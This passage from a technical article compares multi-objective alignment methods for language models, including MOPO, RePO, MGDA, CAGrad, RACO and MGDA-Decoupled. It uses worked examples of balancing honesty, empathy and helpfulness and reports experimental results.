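This is the ideal policy for a weighted sum that gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and uses the multipliers as the other weights. With floors, the developer therefore doesn't have to guess the weights. But a small β still narrows the policy, and training still can't reinforce a reply that the model never produces.

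Floors also don't protect the goal that training maximises. In Lu and Jiang's Lagrangian runs on Qwen2.5, accuracy was the only goal without a floor, and it was the one that fell.

### MOPO

Agnihotri and colleagues presented MOPO at the ICML conference in 2026. The method learns from preference pairs, without reward models. It measures each goal by the chance that a reply would beat a comparison reply, rather than by a score. A floor of 0.6 for honesty would mean winning at least 60% of honesty comparisons on average, so how honest the model must be depends on the replies it is compared with.

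MOPO estimates these chances from limited data, and an estimate that is too high could make a goal appear to meet its minimum when it doesn't. MOPO therefore checks each minimum against a pessimistic estimate, which gives extra weight to the responses that do badly on that goal.

Developers rarely know in advance which floors a model can reach. At regular intervals, MOPO resets each floor to a fixed fraction of the level that an earlier policy achieved. This keeps the floors realistic but weakens them as guarantees. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model dropped to the floor before every reset, ten resets would lower the floor to 35% of the original level. MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent policy, so the model can gradually move further from its starting point than a fixed KL penalty would allow.

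The researchers tested MOPO on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using chat prompts and Reddit posts to summarise. They compared it with MODPO and with RiC and PARM, two methods that take the user's preferred trade-off as an input. The table shows Zephyr-7B's normalised scores from separate reward models after the researchers trained it on three goals.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
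|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning for humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning for harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training for one goal severely damaged the other two, and MOPO avoided this. Agnihotri and colleagues write that MOPO achieved the most balanced trade-offs, but PARM's three scores are closer together. MOPO scores higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness.

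The test closest to honesty measured both avoiding hallucinations and faithfulness to the original post. MOPO beat PARM at avoiding hallucinations with all five models and on faithfulness with three, but many of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Floors that hold only on average

In the example of the discouraged user, suppose the model never produces the kind and candid reply, and the developer maximises helpfulness while requiring average honesty of at least 0.65 and average empathy of at least 0.45. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best mix is about 55% blunt, 23% flattering and 23% bland replies. Because the minimums apply only to averages, this mix meets both even though nearly a quarter of these users get a flattering falsehood.

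The mix includes flattery because each flattering reply raises average empathy, which allows a larger share of blunt replies, the most helpful kind. The blunt replies' high honesty makes up for the flattery's falsehoods. The multipliers settle at about 0.73 for honesty and 1.55 for empathy. At those weights all three replies have the same weighted total, so a small error in either weight could change the mix greatly.

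No mix of the three replies meets floors of 0.8 for honesty and 0.5 for empathy. At least one multiplier would keep growing, which would be a useful sign, absent with a fixed weighted sum, that the model lacks a kind of reply it needs. The floors can be met only when at least 28% of replies are both kind and candid.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in safety training and call it "safety compensation". In their example, a positive cost means a reply is unsafe. One reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

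They also saw this in practice when they started from a model that already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with that limit did not make it safer.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so a very safe reply can't offset an unsafe one. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. RePO trains on safe replies using only the helpfulness reward and applies the safety penalty to unsafe ones. When they applied it to the same starting model, the number of unsafe replies fell.

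For the discouraged user, a developer could keep the average floors and also require every reply to score at least 0.6 for honesty.

| Requirement | Blunt | Flattering | Bland | Average honesty | Average empathy | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average floors only | 55% | 23% | 23% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Average floors, and honesty of at least 0.6 in every reply | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

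The extra rule removes all the flattery and lowers helpfulness by about 0.05. Like a conditional reward, it stops empathy from compensating for a lie. But most replies are now bland, because the bland reply is the only one that is honest enough and can also raise average empathy.

A rule applied to every reply also depends more on accurate scoring, since one wrong score can disqualify a good reply. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that enforcing a limit on each response makes training "brittle" and concentrates it on the worst violations. Its method penalises the model only when the average across responses exceeds the limit, so bluntly honest replies could still offset flattering ones.

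*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm, does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit. The paper proposes a framework that guarantees this with a chosen probability.

### Updates that improve every goal

Gradient methods adjust each training update instead of setting a target for the finished model. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit improves honesty by 4 points and lowers empathy by 2, while raising the second by one unit improves both by 1. The gradients are therefore (4, 1) for honesty and (−2, 1) for empathy.

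With equal weights, the update follows the average gradient, (1, 1). Honesty improves by 5 points and empathy falls by 1. Yet raising only the second parameter would have improved both.

MGDA finds that second direction. If $g_i$ is the gradient for goal $i$, it chooses the weights $c_i$ that solve

$$\min_c\ \left\|\sum_i c_i\, g_i\right\| \quad \text{with} \quad c_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i c_i = 1$$

In the example, the weights are one third for honesty and two thirds for empathy, which gives the update (0, 1). For a step of a given size, this direction gives the largest possible gain to whichever goal gains least. If no direction improves every goal, the shortest combination has length zero and training stops. Researchers call such a point Pareto critical.

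MGDA has two drawbacks. It doesn't use the developer's weights, and it gives more weight to goals with small gradients. A goal the model has almost mastered has a gradient near zero, so MGDA can give it nearly all the weight and stop making progress on the others.

CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, starts from the weighted average gradient $g_0$ and allows a limited correction. It chooses the update $d$ that solves

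$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$, which is less than 1, limits how far the update can move from the average. The next table compares the three methods in the two-parameter example.

| Method | Update | Change in honesty | Change in empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | +5 | −1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.37, 1.32) | +2.8 | +0.6 |
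| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |

CAGrad keeps more of the gain in honesty than MGDA does, and empathy still improves. With stronger conflict or a smaller $c$, performance on one goal could still fall.

### RACO

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt CAGrad to DPO, with a separate loss for each goal. They found that CAGrad's correction could favour a goal the developer had given little weight. Their method, RACO, therefore caps each goal's share of the correction at its assigned weight.

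Suppose the developer weights quality at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2, but the correction weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. RACO caps the conciseness weight in the correction at the developer's 0.2, so the correction now favours quality by 3 to 2. RACO then rescales the correction to its usual length, so the cap has no effect when the whole correction goes to one goal.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is Pareto critical and also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss. So RACO stays consistent with the developer's weights, but its correction mainly changes the path of training, because ordinary weighted training could settle at the same kind of point.

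One test used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Humans judged their quality, and the shorter summary in each pair counted as more concise. The two goals favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared RACO with a weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. On Llama, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

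This test measured how strongly the model favoured the winning summary over the losing one. When the two goals rank a pair of summaries in opposite order, any gain on one goal is an equal loss on the other, so an overall gain on both must come from the pairs they rank the same way. RACO seems to learn more from those pairs, but it doesn't remove the conflict in the rest.

The researchers also trained four models, versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with about 4 billion parameters, for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared replies from models trained with RACO with those from the two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won less than half the time in 6 of 24 comparisons, with a low of 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that in some settings RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which this judge would penalise. The percentages are consistent with 166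 judgments per comparison, which would give a margin of error of about eight points, so several results don't show which method is better.

Capping the correction helped most when the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and made little difference when they were equal. The best value of $c$ ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model, so a developer would still have to tune it.

### MGDA-Decoupled

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, April 2026) addresses MGDA's bias towards small gradients. The method divides each goal's gradient by that goal's current loss before choosing the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. A goal with a large loss and a small gradient is probably still far from being learned, so it gets more weight. A nearly mastered goal has a small loss as well as a small gradient, so it no longer dominates the weighting.

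The first test of MGDA-Decoupled used an artificial problem with two parameters and two goals that share the same best solution. MGDA-Decoupled reached that solution in 265 steps and equal weighting in 1,201, while ordinary MGDA stalled.

In their test on language models, Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but not for empathy. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with the best-rated reply in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

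| Model and measure | Before training | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Gemma, overall | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, honesty | −45.2 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −61.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Qwen, overall | −64.1 | −60.1 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four goals with both models, but only by about one point overall. The researchers tested whether each method improved on the original model, not whether it beat equal weights.

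More importantly, equal weights had already improved every goal in both models, so there was no collapse to prevent. The strong KL penalty (β = 0.5) may be one reason. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that it pulls every goal towards the same reference model, which makes the goals' gradients more alike. A harder test was possible, because Tsoi and Dönmez saw honesty fall at every weight on the same dataset.

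The honesty scores are also weak evidence of the kind of honesty a discouraged user needs. GPT-4o declared a tie in 47% of Gemma's honesty comparisons, which the researchers attribute partly to creative prompts that contain few facts to check. Balancing the objectives better also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. In one sample, the equally weighted model wrongly wrote that no evidence had ever linked a specific person to the Lindbergh kidnapping. The MGDA-Decoupled model correctly named the man convicted, but its summary called the case both unsolved and solved.

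### When gradients are not the problem

RACO and MGDA-Decoupled are designed for conflicting gradients, but Lu and Jiang saw accuracy fall without strong gradient conflict, even when they used ordinary MGDA. They did not test RACO or MGDA-Decoupled, which might have done better.

The evidence for minimum levels and gradient corrections is promising but narrow. Most of the experiments used two or three goals, models with at most 8 billion parameters and automatic judges. None trained a model for both honesty and empathy, and the main results measure average quality, not whether the model still gives a variety of good replies.

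In the discouraged user's case, gradient methods have the same problem as minimum levels. With only the three common replies, MGDA would stop immediately because no change in their proportions improves every goal. 30% of the replies would still be flattering. CAGrad would keep optimizing for the developer's weights, and the score on at least one goal would fall.

If training does sample the kind and candid reply, some direction improves all three goals. But the reply is so rare that, in a simple model with one parameter for each kind of reply, MGDA's combined gradient would be less than 1/80 as long as the gradient from equal weights. So the developer would still need to make the reply more common, for example by adding human-written examples before reinforcement learning.
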